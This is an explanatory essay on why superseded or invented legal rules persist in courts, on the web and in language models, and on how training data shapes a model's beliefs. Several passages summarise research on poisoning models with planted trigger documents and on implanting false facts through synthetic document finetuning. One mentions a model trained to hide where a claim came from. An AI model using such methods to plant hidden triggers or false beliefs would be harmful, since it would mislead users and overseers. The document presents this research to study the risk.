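Britain, Australia and Canada publish dated versions of their statutes, but Germany has no official, machine-readable collection of past versions, so Prior and colleagues relied on a private website. An amending law may list only the changes, leaving someone else to work out the new text. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.

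Guidance about the law can go out of date without anyone noticing. The £13 company fee in Google's AI overview came from an outdated, neglected page. Di Tunno and Starr explain that such pages used to attract almost no readers, but AI search tools look for pages that match a narrow question. The Department for Business and Trade redirected 150 pages, about 0.02% of the 700,000 published on GOV.UK as of February 2024.

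The department plans to review new guidance at least every six months. Each page has a box showing that staff have reviewed it and when the next review is due, so readers can see when a review is overdue. Everyone who saw the box in user research said it made them more likely to use and trust the page, though this doesn't show that the pages are more accurate.

The department chose redirects over warning banners partly to keep AI tools from using the old pages at all. A study described in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* gives some support for this caution, because outdated documents caused models to abandon correct answers. Stating explicitly when the old evidence stopped applying helped the larger models, so a dated banner might still be better than nothing where a page has to stay online.

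### Tests of models on superseded law

*CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) contains 6,294 short claims about American constitutional and federal law, written in everyday language. Of these, 2,885 agree with a Supreme Court decision, 2,909 contradict one, and 500 rely on a decision that the court later overruled.

The researchers built the overruled claims mostly by machine:

1. A language model turned expert summaries of 3,299 cases into general statements of law. A second model removed statements that the summaries did not support or that repeated or contradicted others from the same case, leaving 7,583.
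2. Comparing every statement with every other would have meant over 25 million comparisons. The researchers instead used a numerical measure of similarity in meaning to select 199,203 pairs from different cases.
3. The second model found 1,946 contradictions among these pairs. It then received the dates of both rulings, with instructions to treat them as consistent where possible.
4. Where the model still saw an overruling, the researchers checked whether the later case had an outcome such as "reversed" or "remanded".

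The last check is weak because "reversed" normally describes what the Supreme Court did to the lower court's judgment, not to its own precedent. Human reviewers accepted 44 of the 59 overruled claims they reviewed for the test set, a lower share than for the other two kinds. A lawyer found no problems in a sample of 50 test claims, but nobody reviewed the 457 overruled claims in the training set in the same way. The dataset also doesn't account for overrides by Congress, so some claims it labels as supported may be out of date.

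Putta and colleagues gave the 500 test claims to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It classified 60.0% correctly without web search and 57.4% with it, a difference of 13 claims that could be due to chance. Search also made the model slightly worse at naming the relevant cases, partly because it returned cases outside the list the model had to choose from. Only 43 of the test claims concerned overruled law, and the published accuracy combines all three kinds of claim, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model handles overruling. GPT-4o also dates from 2024 and is far behind current models.

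Prior and colleagues tested newer models on 312 German questions whose answers depend on which version of a statute applies. Some questions concerned amendments made after the models' training data ended, and others concerned past events governed by an older version. The table shows how often the models reached the right outcome on questions about a single provision. The last column gives results for the better of two methods that supplied the models with only statutes in force on the relevant date.

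| Model | Law that applies | No documents | Web search | Dated statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Newly amended | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Newly amended | 24% | 63% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older version | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older version | 35% | 64% | 81% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Older version | 37% | 40% | 50% |

Web search helped in four of the five rows, a better result than in CaseFacts, but a collection of dated statutes helped more in all five. Many of the questions had a yes-or-no answer, so even a score of 50% may reflect guessing. Without documents, neither model gave fully correct reasoning on any question about newly amended law. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined to answer 22 of these 115 questions, but otherwise the models mostly applied the old rule with confidence.

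Even recalling the right version of a law is difficult for models. In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the name of a Chinese statute and a date, and asked which version was in force. The best score was about 61%.

Models also make mistakes when the overruling decision is in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues gave models the full text of each overruling decision and asked which case or cases it had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 73% completely right and GPT-5 got 71%. GPT-5 got 82% right for decisions since 1954 but only 35% for the 17 decisions before 1882. A model could therefore be trained on both the old case and the decision that overruled it and still fail to connect them.

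The best models of late 2026 may do much better, but the evidence is incomplete. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 downloadable models either the law in force at the time of a case or today's text. With today's text, the models scored lower by 0.25 points out of 10 on cases involving amended law and by 0.79 where the legislature had repealed the law. The drop was 0.45 points where an amendment had changed the rule, and there was no drop where it had changed only the wording. The leading commercial models answered from memory or with the correct historical text, so this experiment does not show how much an outdated text would mislead them. None of the 53 legal benchmarks the researchers reviewed grades whether a model used the right version of the law.

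### Do lawyers copy without reading?

Research on science suggests that false claims persist because authors copy without reading, corrections do not reach later readers, and repetition makes a claim look well established. All of this happens in law too, but lawyers and courts have some checks that scientists lack.

Alsbrook (2024) writes in *Untangling Unreliable Citations* that copying and pasting citations has become accepted practice among American lawyers. Her main example is a federal rule for questioning a company's representative under oath. The rule requires a party to describe the topics with "reasonable particularity". A Kansas judge used the phrase "painstaking specificity", and later lawyers and judges repeated it as if it set a higher standard. The mistake made it harder for people to question the companies they were suing, and Kansas judges now interpret the rule in different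 ways.

Copying can also spread invented authorities. EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) describes *Dec v. Mullin*, in which a lawyer copied citations from an earlier brief without checking them, and some of the cited cases did not exist.

Opposing lawyers can stop such errors, and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that they often point out invented cases. But the opposing lawyers in *Dec* missed the errors, and the judges criticised them for it. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the court itself discovered that 21 of 23 case quotations in a brief were false, according to WisBlawg's *Does Fee Denial Signal New Expectations for Detecting Opposing Counsel’s AI Hallucinations?* (2025).

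Some of these failures occur because checking citations costs money. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, points out that clients pay for the time spent checking and that many citations support minor or uncontroversial points. When software finds an apparent error, a lawyer still has to work out whether it is only a typo. Opponents are therefore most likely to catch a false claim that could decide the case, while a false statement of background law that looks harmless may get through.

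### Do corrections reach later readers?

Overruling works much better than retraction. Widiss and Brian Broughman compared Supreme Court decisions that the Court had overruled, decisions that Congress had overridden, and similar decisions that were still good law. For each decision, they subtracted negative citations from positive and neutral ones and tracked the difference for up to ten years after the change. The difference fell rapidly after an overruling.

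Citations to overridden decisions fell only slightly faster after the override than citations to decisions that were still good law. This resembles the finding that retracted clinical trials lose citations no faster than other trials. Some later citations were proper because the old law still governed earlier events, so the researchers left out the year of the change and the next two years. The result held when they varied that period.

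Widiss also read cases decided after Congress broadened the legal definition of disability in 2008. Some courts applied the old, narrower decisions without mentioning the new Act, even though the events in those cases had happened after it took effect.

Judges who still cite an overridden decision often seem not to know that Congress changed the law. Broughman and Widiss (2017) found in *After the Override* that citations fell faster when Congress had rejected a decision as wrong than when it was merely updating the law. If judges were deliberately resisting Congress, citations should have fallen more slowly after a rejection. Rejections also get more publicity, and citators flag many of them within months. Publicity probably also kept later courts from relying on *Varghese*, which suggests that legal corrections work when someone makes them conspicuous.

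### Does repetition create authority?

In 2002 the Supreme Court described the rate at which sex offenders reoffend as "frightening and high". Ellman and Ellman, in *Frightening and High*, argue that the court was mistaken about the statistics, but found the phrase in 91 judicial opinions. This was a claim about fact, but errors about the law spread in the same way. Widiss found several cases in which one court misunderstood the 2008 disability Act and other courts followed its reasoning.

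In law, unlike in science, an institution can settle a question by decision, so a court's authority matters more than the number of citations. A single appeals court ruling can end a mistake that a hundred trial judges below it have repeated.

Courts can also turn an error into law. If the appeals court responsible for Kansas adopted "painstaking specificity" as the standard, trial judges in its region would have to apply it, and the claim would become true there. Repeated citation cannot make a scientific claim true, such as the claim that a patient's muscle fibres produce beta amyloid.

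### Web pages without these checks

No opposing party, citator or appeals court checks most web pages about law. Suppose a German landlord wrote in a 2023 post that tenants must sign their objections by hand. That was accurate then but has been false since January 2025. No editor will flag the post, and the landlord may have no reason to look at it again. If the post doesn't cite the amended section of the civil code, a search for pages that cite that section will miss it, whereas a scientific paper's reference list would show what the paper relies on.

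A website owner can rewrite or remove a page in minutes, which is an advantage over journals and courts. But the landlord, unlike the Department for Business and Trade, has no staff to look for outdated pages, and a correction would not reach anyone who had already copied the post.

A developer who collects court opinions from free websites gets the overruled ones without the warning flags that professional legal databases attach. The model may also learn from the overruling decision, if it is in the corpus. When a legislature overrides a decision, the correction may exist only in an amended statute that never mentions the old case.

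## What training does with a repeated false claim

When a law changes, the web may hold thousands of pages that state the old rule and only a few that state the new one. Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to fit all of these pages, so the relative number of pages stating each rule affects which one the model later gives. The number of pages that repeat an invented rule, such as the driving curfew, matters in the same way.

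### What the training loss measures

Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model's estimates fit the text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, write it as:

L = average of −log₂ p(y | x)

Here x is the text so far, y is the token that actually comes next, and p(y | x) is the probability the model assigned to that token. The loss for that token is 1 if the probability was 50%, 2 if it was 25%, and about 6.6 if it was 1%. The loss is zero only if the probability was 100%.

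This formula does not depend on whether a sentence is true. If a page says that drivers over 60 must stay off the road from 10 pm, the loss is lowest when the model predicts "10 pm", whatever the real rules are. The page's publisher and date affect the loss only if they appear in the text before the claim. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) gives the example of Britain's prime minister. Text collected in 2020 names Boris Johnson and text from 2022 names Rishi Sunak, and training raises the probability of both.

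A model might still learn to tell true statements from false ones, because doing so would help it predict the work of careful writers. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested this at different points in pretraining. The researchers filled the prompt with claims that were obviously true or obviously false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". They then tested the model on surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than its year, and on common misconceptions. As training went on, the model switched back and forth between following what was true and following what merely sounded true, rather than improving steadily.

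### 320 pages against 80

Suppose that N pages answer the same question after the same preceding text, and that n_i of them give answer i. The loss for a whole answer is the sum of the losses for its tokens, so the calculation can treat each answer as a single unit. If the model gives answer i the probability p_i, its average loss over the N pages is:

L = −(n_1 log p_1 + n_2 log p_2 + … + n_k log p_k) / N

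The probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. Moving a tiny amount of probability from answer j to answer i reduces the loss if n_i / p_i is larger than n_j / p_j, and increases it if n_i / p_i is smaller. At the lowest possible loss no such move can help, so this ratio must be the same for every answer. Each probability is therefore proportional to the number of pages, which gives:

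p_i = n_i / N

Suppose 320 pages say there is a curfew from 10 pm to 5 am, and 80 pages say there is no curfew. The average loss per page is lowest, at 0.72, when the model gives the curfew a probability of 80% and the denial 20%. A model that gave the denial 99% would be much closer to the truth, but its average loss would be 5.32, and further training on these pages would push it back toward 80% for the curfew.

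The result changes if each of the 320 pages states different hours. Each version then gets 1/400, or 0.25%, while the denial still gets 20%, so the denial is the most likely single answer. But the false versions together still have 80%, so if the software picks answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, four out of five will be false. If it always picks the most likely complete answer, it will pick the denial.

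In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with invented facts. They trained GPT-2, a small early model, on text from simulated experts who each knew only some of the facts and made independent random errors about the rest. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly when it always chose the most likely next token. When it sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts. An earlier paper, *Transcendence* (2024), proves that favoring more likely tokens can also remove random errors from the text of a single source.

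This helps less with false legal claims than you would expect from the numbers. Software usually picks one token at a time, not a complete answer. If all 320 pages begin "Drivers over 60 must stay off the road from", the model gives that opening a probability of 80%, and only the hours that follow are uncertain. Software that always takes the most likely token would choose the false opening and then fill in some hours. The pages give different start times, but they all say there is a curfew, so a driver who asks whether there is one would probably get a yes.

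False claims about law also tend to match one another because people copy them. The fake news sites rewrote the same few stories, and pages that state a repealed rule nearly all state the same one. Invented case citations probably vary more, since a chatbot can produce a different case name each time.

Abreu and colleagues accept that people often share misconceptions, so people's errors do not cancel out. They describe another way a model could be more accurate than its sources. If people write mostly about subjects they understand, the correct answer will be common in the text even if most people do not know it. Lawyers, for instance, comment on legal questions more than other people do. In a second experiment, models did well when there were enough experts who kept closely to their own subjects. Invented rules do not meet this condition because they start in a data void, where experts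 have not yet written anything.

### What the example leaves out

The 320 and 80 should be the numbers of pages left after the developer prepares the corpus. If 300 of the false pages were identical, removing duplicates could reduce them to one, leaving 21 false pages against 80 denials. The curfew's probability would then fall from 80% to about 21%. Repeating pages with high quality scores would instead increase the weight of any false page among them.

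The example also assumes that the same text comes before every answer. But a fake news site and a transport department write differently, and a model can learn to continue each in its own way. The answer to a driver's question therefore depends partly on which pages the question resembles. Labeling each page with its source would also change the preceding text.

Style may matter even when the content is the same. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, mention an earlier finding that models trained on conflicting information favour formal, well-written text with few spelling errors. This preference would help an official page, but also a fake article that software had written in clean prose.

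A model's other knowledge also affects the result. Pham and colleagues removed this influence by training four fairly small models on biographies of invented people. For 1,000 of these people, the text included two biographies that disagreed about one fact, such as which university the person had attended. The researchers compared the predictions forming at each layer of these models with those in models trained on only one version. Both kinds of model became steadily more certain until the last few layers, where the models trained on conflicting biographies became uncertain again and gave some probability to the competing answer. The counting rule predicts roughly this result when the text is evenly divided.

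With familiar facts, the earlier knowledge seems to resist. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, gave already trained Qwen2.5 models further training on text about 52 well-known facts, such as the capital of France. They varied how much of the text gave a plausible wrong answer:

| False share of the text | False answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

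False answers were less common than the counting rule predicts, especially when nearly all the text was false. Part of the gap comes from answers that matched neither version, which usually made up 25% to 35% of the total. Earlier training probably explains some of the rest, since it presumably included many statements that Paris is the capital of France. Models often switched suddenly to the wrong answer, sometimes after giving the right one over a long stretch of training. Most rules of law are much less familiar than the capital of France, so a model may have less earlier knowledge to counter a false version.

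Post-training changes the probabilities again. A developer can reward correct answers, which would raise the probability of the denial if the test questions covered driving curfews, but no developer can write a test for every rule in every jurisdiction. Post-training can also teach a model to recommend checking with the state transport department, which would help with rules that the tests don't cover. The counting rule does not predict how firmly a model keeps to a claim when a user challenges it.

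### A test of consistent and scattered errors

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compared consistent and scattered errors by training small models from scratch, so that earlier knowledge could not interfere. The main corpus contained 5,000 mathematical problems involving arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one version of the corpus and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in the other. One such rule expands a(b + c) as ab + c instead of ab + ac.

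Measuring the result takes some care. In the curfew example with 320 different versions, a test that compared the denial with just one version would find the denial 80 times as likely. The model would appear to favour the truth strongly, although it gave 80% of the probability to false answers. Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong solution that the error-making program could have produced for a problem, an average of 12, and calculated the correct solution's share of the total:

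share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of all P(false_i))

A model that only reproduces the proportions in the corpus would score 50%, however many wrong solutions are possible. The table gives the results for models with 86 million parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. The third row comes from a version of the corpus with four different wrong solutions to each problem, so a model that only reproduces the proportions would score 20%.

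| Wrong solutions in the corpus | Share expected from counting | Correct solution's share |
|---|---|---|
| One random error per problem | 50% | 59.0% |
| One consistent false rule | 50% | 48.8% |
| Four random errors per problem | 20% | 36.1% |
| A fixed number added to one multiplication | 50% | 55.6% |

The model favored the correct solution more often than its share of the corpus would predict when the errors were random, but not when they followed a consistent rule. The 48.8% is slightly below half because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Among problems where both solutions had the same length, the figure was 49.3%.

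The row with four random errors most closely matches 80 denials against 320 different curfews. The correct solution got 36.1%, or 31.4% when Krestnikov counted only solutions of equal length, so scattered errors did even worse than the counting rule predicts. Consistent errors did well when they were in the majority. The smallest model gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one on 90.4% of problems when 80% of the solutions followed the false rule, and on 72.2% when 60% did.

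The last row of the table is an exception. This false rule was also consistent, but it changed only the first multiplication in each solution, adding the same number every time, and left the later steps correct. The correct solution kept an advantage at every model size. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, so it is unclear which kinds of consistent falsehood remove that advantage.

In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov offered a general explanation, since withdrawn, that training favours whatever a model can store most compactly. A true rule takes little space, while random errors have to be memorised one by one. If so, a false rule that takes more space should also lose more probability to the truth. Krestnikov tested this by making the false rule depend on a longer and longer list of numbers. The correct solution's share seemed to rise from 55.6% to 71.8%, but only when compared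 with the one wrong solution in the corpus. When the calculation included every solution the rule could have produced, the share fell slightly, to 51.3%.

The correct solution's share did fall when the model could predict the error from the problem. In another experiment, one digit in the problem determined which wrong solution the corpus contained, and larger models could learn the connection. The correct solution's share was about 43–45%, compared with 55–57% for unpredictable errors. The models may have moved toward the false solutions, or they may only have become less confident in the correct ones. The correct solution was still more likely than the particular wrong solution in the corpus.

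These models are tiny by current standards. In the main experiment, the advantage over random errors appeared only at 86 million parameters, not at three smaller sizes, though the measure gives values that are too low for very small models. Krestnikov found the same contrast between random and consistent errors in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, but made no claims about commercial models.

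A model that has learned to multiply can work out the right answer to a new problem, and a random error doesn't fit what it has learned. But a model can't work out from a general rule whether Australia has a driving curfew, so the extra advantage over random errors could be smaller for legal claims, or absent.

An experiment on ordinary prose gives some support to the result for consistent errors. Krestnikov took 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia and made a false copy of each by replacing names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mixture of true and false paragraphs gave the true version a higher probability in 46% to 49% of pairs, about what chance would produce.

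### How many pages it takes

The counting rule uses only the share of pages that support a claim, so it gives the same result for four pages against one as for 320 against 80. That share affects which answer a real model favours, but whether the model learns any answer depends on the number of pages, and it may learn nothing from five.

The classic evidence comes from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022), which searched several training corpora for documents that mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000. The document counts are rough, because only a third of the documents in a sample the researchers checked by hand contained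 enough information to answer the question.

People did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about obscure subjects are not harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents for a selection of questions. The second version was much less accurate on questions that had originally had many documents, so those documents were probably the cause of the higher accuracy. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports the same link between frequency and recall in an OLMo model, where it appeared early in pretraining and grew stronger. Both papers concern true facts, but the training loss is computed the same way for false statements, so repetition should help a model learn those too.

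The number of copies a model needs to see before it remembers a claim depends on the model and on the rest of the corpus. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted passages, biographies and test questions into training text up to 256 times each. For the same number of copies, models with eight billion parameters remembered the inserted text less well after training on 500 billion tokens than after training on 100 billion. Larger models needed fewer copies than smaller ones. When the inserted text appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten it. Models also learned facts from differently worded versions of a biography, so a network of sites can teach a model a story even if it keeps rewording it.

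Very small models may learn nothing from text that makes up too little of the corpus. Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model on a mix of invented biographies and web pages. When biographies made up 20% of the training text, the model remembered almost none of them, even after each had appeared about 3,000 times. The researchers attribute this to limited capacity, because a small model reduces its loss more by learning common patterns in web text than by storing facts about individual people. Larger models can learn the biographies when they make up a smaller proportion of the text.

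A falling loss does not guarantee that a model keeps a particular fact. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes models trained repeatedly on the same new text. Their predictions of the text improved and then levelled off, but their recall of its facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. The models learned little about subjects that appeared rarely.

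*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to point the other way. A roughly constant number of planted documents could be enough to change a model's behaviour, even when larger models trained on far more clean text. The researchers tested whether a model responded abnormally to a trigger phrase, and it behaved normally without one, so the result does not directly measure false beliefs. Little or nothing else in the corpus would have shown what should follow that phrase, so the planted documents had almost no competition. A false claim about night driving, by contrast, has to compete with any denials and with everything else the corpus contains about driving, and it has to appear in answers to ordinary questions.

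Wei and colleagues may also have found a different result because they enlarged the corpus but kept the model the same size, whereas Souly and colleagues mostly enlarged both together. If larger models need fewer copies, enlarging the model could partly offset the effect of enlarging the corpus.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a medical review, describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests did not change. The same share of Olmo 3's pretraining text would be 59 million tokens, or about 98,000 articles of 600 tokens each. Researchers have also taught models false facts by training them further on machine-written documents. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that this typically took between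 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

These numbers don't give a threshold for a false law, because the models, claims and training stages all differ. But they suggest that repealed law is more likely than the curfew to enter a model's weights. The curfew was only one of the invented stories on the roughly 70 websites that Pickr found. A rule that was in force for 30 years may appear on tens of thousands of pages, nearly all of which agree, while its replacement appears on a few hundred. The counting rule would then strongly favour the old version, which fits the results of the German tests on amended law.

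## How plausibility affects what a model comes to believe

Repetition is better at making a model believe some false claims than others. Researchers taught a model that Kansas voters had removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022, although voters had kept them, and the model went on defending the claim in an argument. The same method worked less well for the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

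### What it means for a model to believe a claim

A model can repeat a claim without using it for anything else. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) uses the term "belief depth" for how closely a claim added to a model behaves like knowledge from pretraining. One false claim in the study was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F; the usual temperature is 350°F.

The researchers first tested whether the model uses the claim in related work. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

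The second test is whether the claim survives a challenge. The researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense. They also had it find the error in a text that stated the claim, and had another model argue with it for four turns.

The third test uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes a sentence. A linear probe is a simple program that learns to predict from these numbers whether the sentence is true. The researchers trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the added claim. If the probe marks the claim as true, the model is representing it much as it represents real knowledge.

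Here, a model "believes" a claim to the extent that it passes these tests. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model trained this way may be playing a role, or may hold the claim only in some contexts. For example, the model trained on the false inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but still identified it as false when asked to criticise a text.

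### Teaching a model 24 false facts

The researchers chose 24 false facts and sorted them by how plausible a model would find them:

| Class | Facts | Example | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the training data ended | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing in the training data |
| Earlier events | 5 | Kansas voters approved the abortion amendment | Reports of the real event |
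| Subtle technical claims | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Expert knowledge |
| Absurd claims | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

They taught these facts by synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. For each fact, a language model described a world in which the fact was true, then wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world, each about 500 tokens long. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web texts and trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on the mixture. They normally taught each copy of the model only one fact. They also put a special marker at the start of each synthetic document. Without the marker and the ordinary text, the model tended to bring up its new fact in unrelated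 conversations.

Except with the absurd claims, the trained models usually applied the false fact in their work and kept to it when challenged. The Kansas model wrote that "according to verified information" the amendment had passed by 52% to 48% and had triggered a six-week abortion ban. When the researchers asked it to find the error in that answer, it raised a minor objection about the ban and repeated that the amendment had passed.

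Extra reasoning didn't help either. The researchers taught six of the false claims to Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason at length before answering. While reasoning, it switched between the true and false versions at most 10% of the time. When it switched on the more plausible claims, it usually went from the true version to the false one.

The ordinary probe classified most of the false facts as true, but not the most absurd ones. The researchers then used a smaller Llama model to train a stricter probe to find any consistent difference between true facts and the false ones they had added. It detected most of the false facts but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

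The model's probability of giving the false answer before training predicted much of the difference in how strongly it came to believe each false claim, with an r² of about 0.6 on most measures (1 would be a perfect prediction). Belief was about the same whether the documents attributed a claim to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody.

The scores for events after the training data ended should be read with some caution. The researchers picked surprising real events, so the false version was often what an untrained model would have guessed anyway. Another model graded the answers, and the scores exclude any it labeled ambiguous.

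A model that sincerely believes a false claim may show few other signs of a problem. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two ways of teaching models the same false facts. Most models trained on text describing a world where the fact was true came to believe it. For 11 of 12 facts, this text also caused less misalignment, or drift towards harmful behaviour, than the other training data. Tests for harmful behaviour might therefore miss a model that has learned false claims about law from sincere web pages.

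### False facts in the prompt

Slocum and colleagues also tried putting the false fact in the model's standing instructions. They had Claude write 20 persuasive versions for each fact and used the most effective one. The model applied the fact in its tasks but often gave it up under pressure. When the researchers told the Kansas model that it had learned something false, it correctly answered that voters had defeated the amendment.

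Training can deepen such beliefs. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about thousands of false facts, always putting the relevant fact first in the prompt. They then tested the model with false facts it had never seen, and counted it as believing a fact only if it acted on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

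On some questions about consequences and estimates, the model did almost as well as one trained on that single fact. However, it changed its answer more often than that model when a user pushed back. When the researchers translated its activations into words, they found few terms such as "false" or "mistaken", which suggests that it did not internally represent the facts as false.

The researchers then rewarded the model for never mentioning the prompt. After that, it usually believed even facts presented as news articles or policy documents, though it may only have learned to hide where they came from. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on most of the facts but usually named the prompt as their source. Prompted beliefs are therefore not always shallow, but ordinary chatbots have not had this training. When the original Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact, it almost always said where the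 fact came from.

### Warnings in the training text

Many texts that contain a false claim also include a warning about it. Fact-checkers quote invented rules to debunk them, journals label retracted papers, and Judge Castel watermarked the fake *Varghese* opinion. These warnings may do little to stop a model trained on the text from learning the false claim as fact.

Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every synthetic document saying the document was meant to make a language model believe something false. A longer version also listed the false parts. Both notices weakened belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. When the researchers showed the model these documents and asked about them, it easily recognised them as false. Either it did not use this ability during training, or it learned the claims anyway.

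*Negation Neglect* describes a similar effect in a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The model was trained on documents containing made-up stories, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, along with repeated warnings that the stories were false. Its average belief in the stories rose from 2.5% to 88.6%.

A better-worded denial can help. According to *When 'This Is False' Doesn't Stick* (2026), a podcast about the research, adding the name of the real winner reduced average belief from about 89% to about 40%, but it helped much less with plausible claims. Putting the denial in the same sentence as the claim did work, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the gold". If this is also true of law, the sentence "there is no night curfew for drivers over 60" should teach a model the right rule, while a full copy of the fake article under the heading "False" could teach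 it that the curfew exists.

When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which it was instructed to pretend that a false fact was true, it did not believe the fact afterwards. The same instruction at the top of a document only partly prevented the belief.

These results are a problem for *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025), which proposes adding fact-checked falsehoods to finetuning data, each with a label and a correction. These examples would make up 5–10% of the text. Depending on the wording, a model might learn the falsehood instead of the correction.

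Nobody has yet explained why models ignore the warnings. In an online discussion of *Negation Neglect*, one reader suggested that models learn in pretraining not to take labels such as "fake news" at face value. The reader also doubted that this way of teaching false facts would keep working on future models.

### The story of arson arrests

The false story of arson arrests that Tian and Rizoiu's models learned from Facebook posts was also plausible, because police had taken legal action against 183 people, though some had only received cautions. The models had trained on accurate passages about that action as well as on the posts, but 15 of their 36 answers still presented the false story as fact.

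Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a search for "183" would have missed more than half of them. To find out which part of the posts taught the false story, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the legal wording separately and collected 12 answers for each combination:

| Number in the training text | Legal wording | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
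|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0 | 0 |
| 183 | Charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0 | 5 |
| 24 | Arrested for arson | 7 | 0 |
| 183 | Arrested for arson | 8 | 5 |

The models learned the false legal wording even when the number beside it was right. A fact-checker who corrects only the number would leave the main error in place. The experiment was small and covered only one family of claims. The main text names the model as Qwen3.5, but the appendix lists Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model.

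### Direct answers and later decisions

Asking a model directly about a false claim may not reveal how the claim affects its other work. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a guessing game. They trained eight models on repeated false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Each game used a board of eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. Without seeing the board, the model answered seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital was one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picked the city that best matched the answers.

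After training on 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct comparisons, but it won only 3% to 21% of the games. That was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than for models trained on true statements. Many other games failed because a mix of true and false answers pointed to a third city. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 88% to 62%, although the false capital's win rate rose by only about 10 points.

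A model could answer a direct question correctly and still make a bad decision. After 500 false statements per country, the smallest model ranked the true capital above the false one in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice switched from the true capital to the false one.

The false capitals contradicted very familiar facts, and the training text repeated them in only five sentence patterns. Slocum and colleagues found that when the documents were more varied, a claim affected more of a model's work on related tasks, but its direct answers changed little. An invented rule that many websites describe in different ways might therefore influence a model's decisions more than the false capitals did.

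Tian and Rizoiu also tried to repair the models. After further training on text that left out the affected countries, answers naming the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true statements restored correct answers to direct questions, but its effect on the game depended on how the models had learned the falsehoods.

Where false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96% of comparisons. But they won only 10.8% of their games, down from over 80% before the correction and slightly worse than picking a card at random. Models that had never learned the falsehoods won 88.4% after the same corrective training, so the training alone did not cause the drop.

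When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, the corrected models still won 82.7% of their games. Web text about law probably resembles this mix, since accurate pages usually remain online. Both results come from three runs of one small model.

### Why false law may be easy to learn

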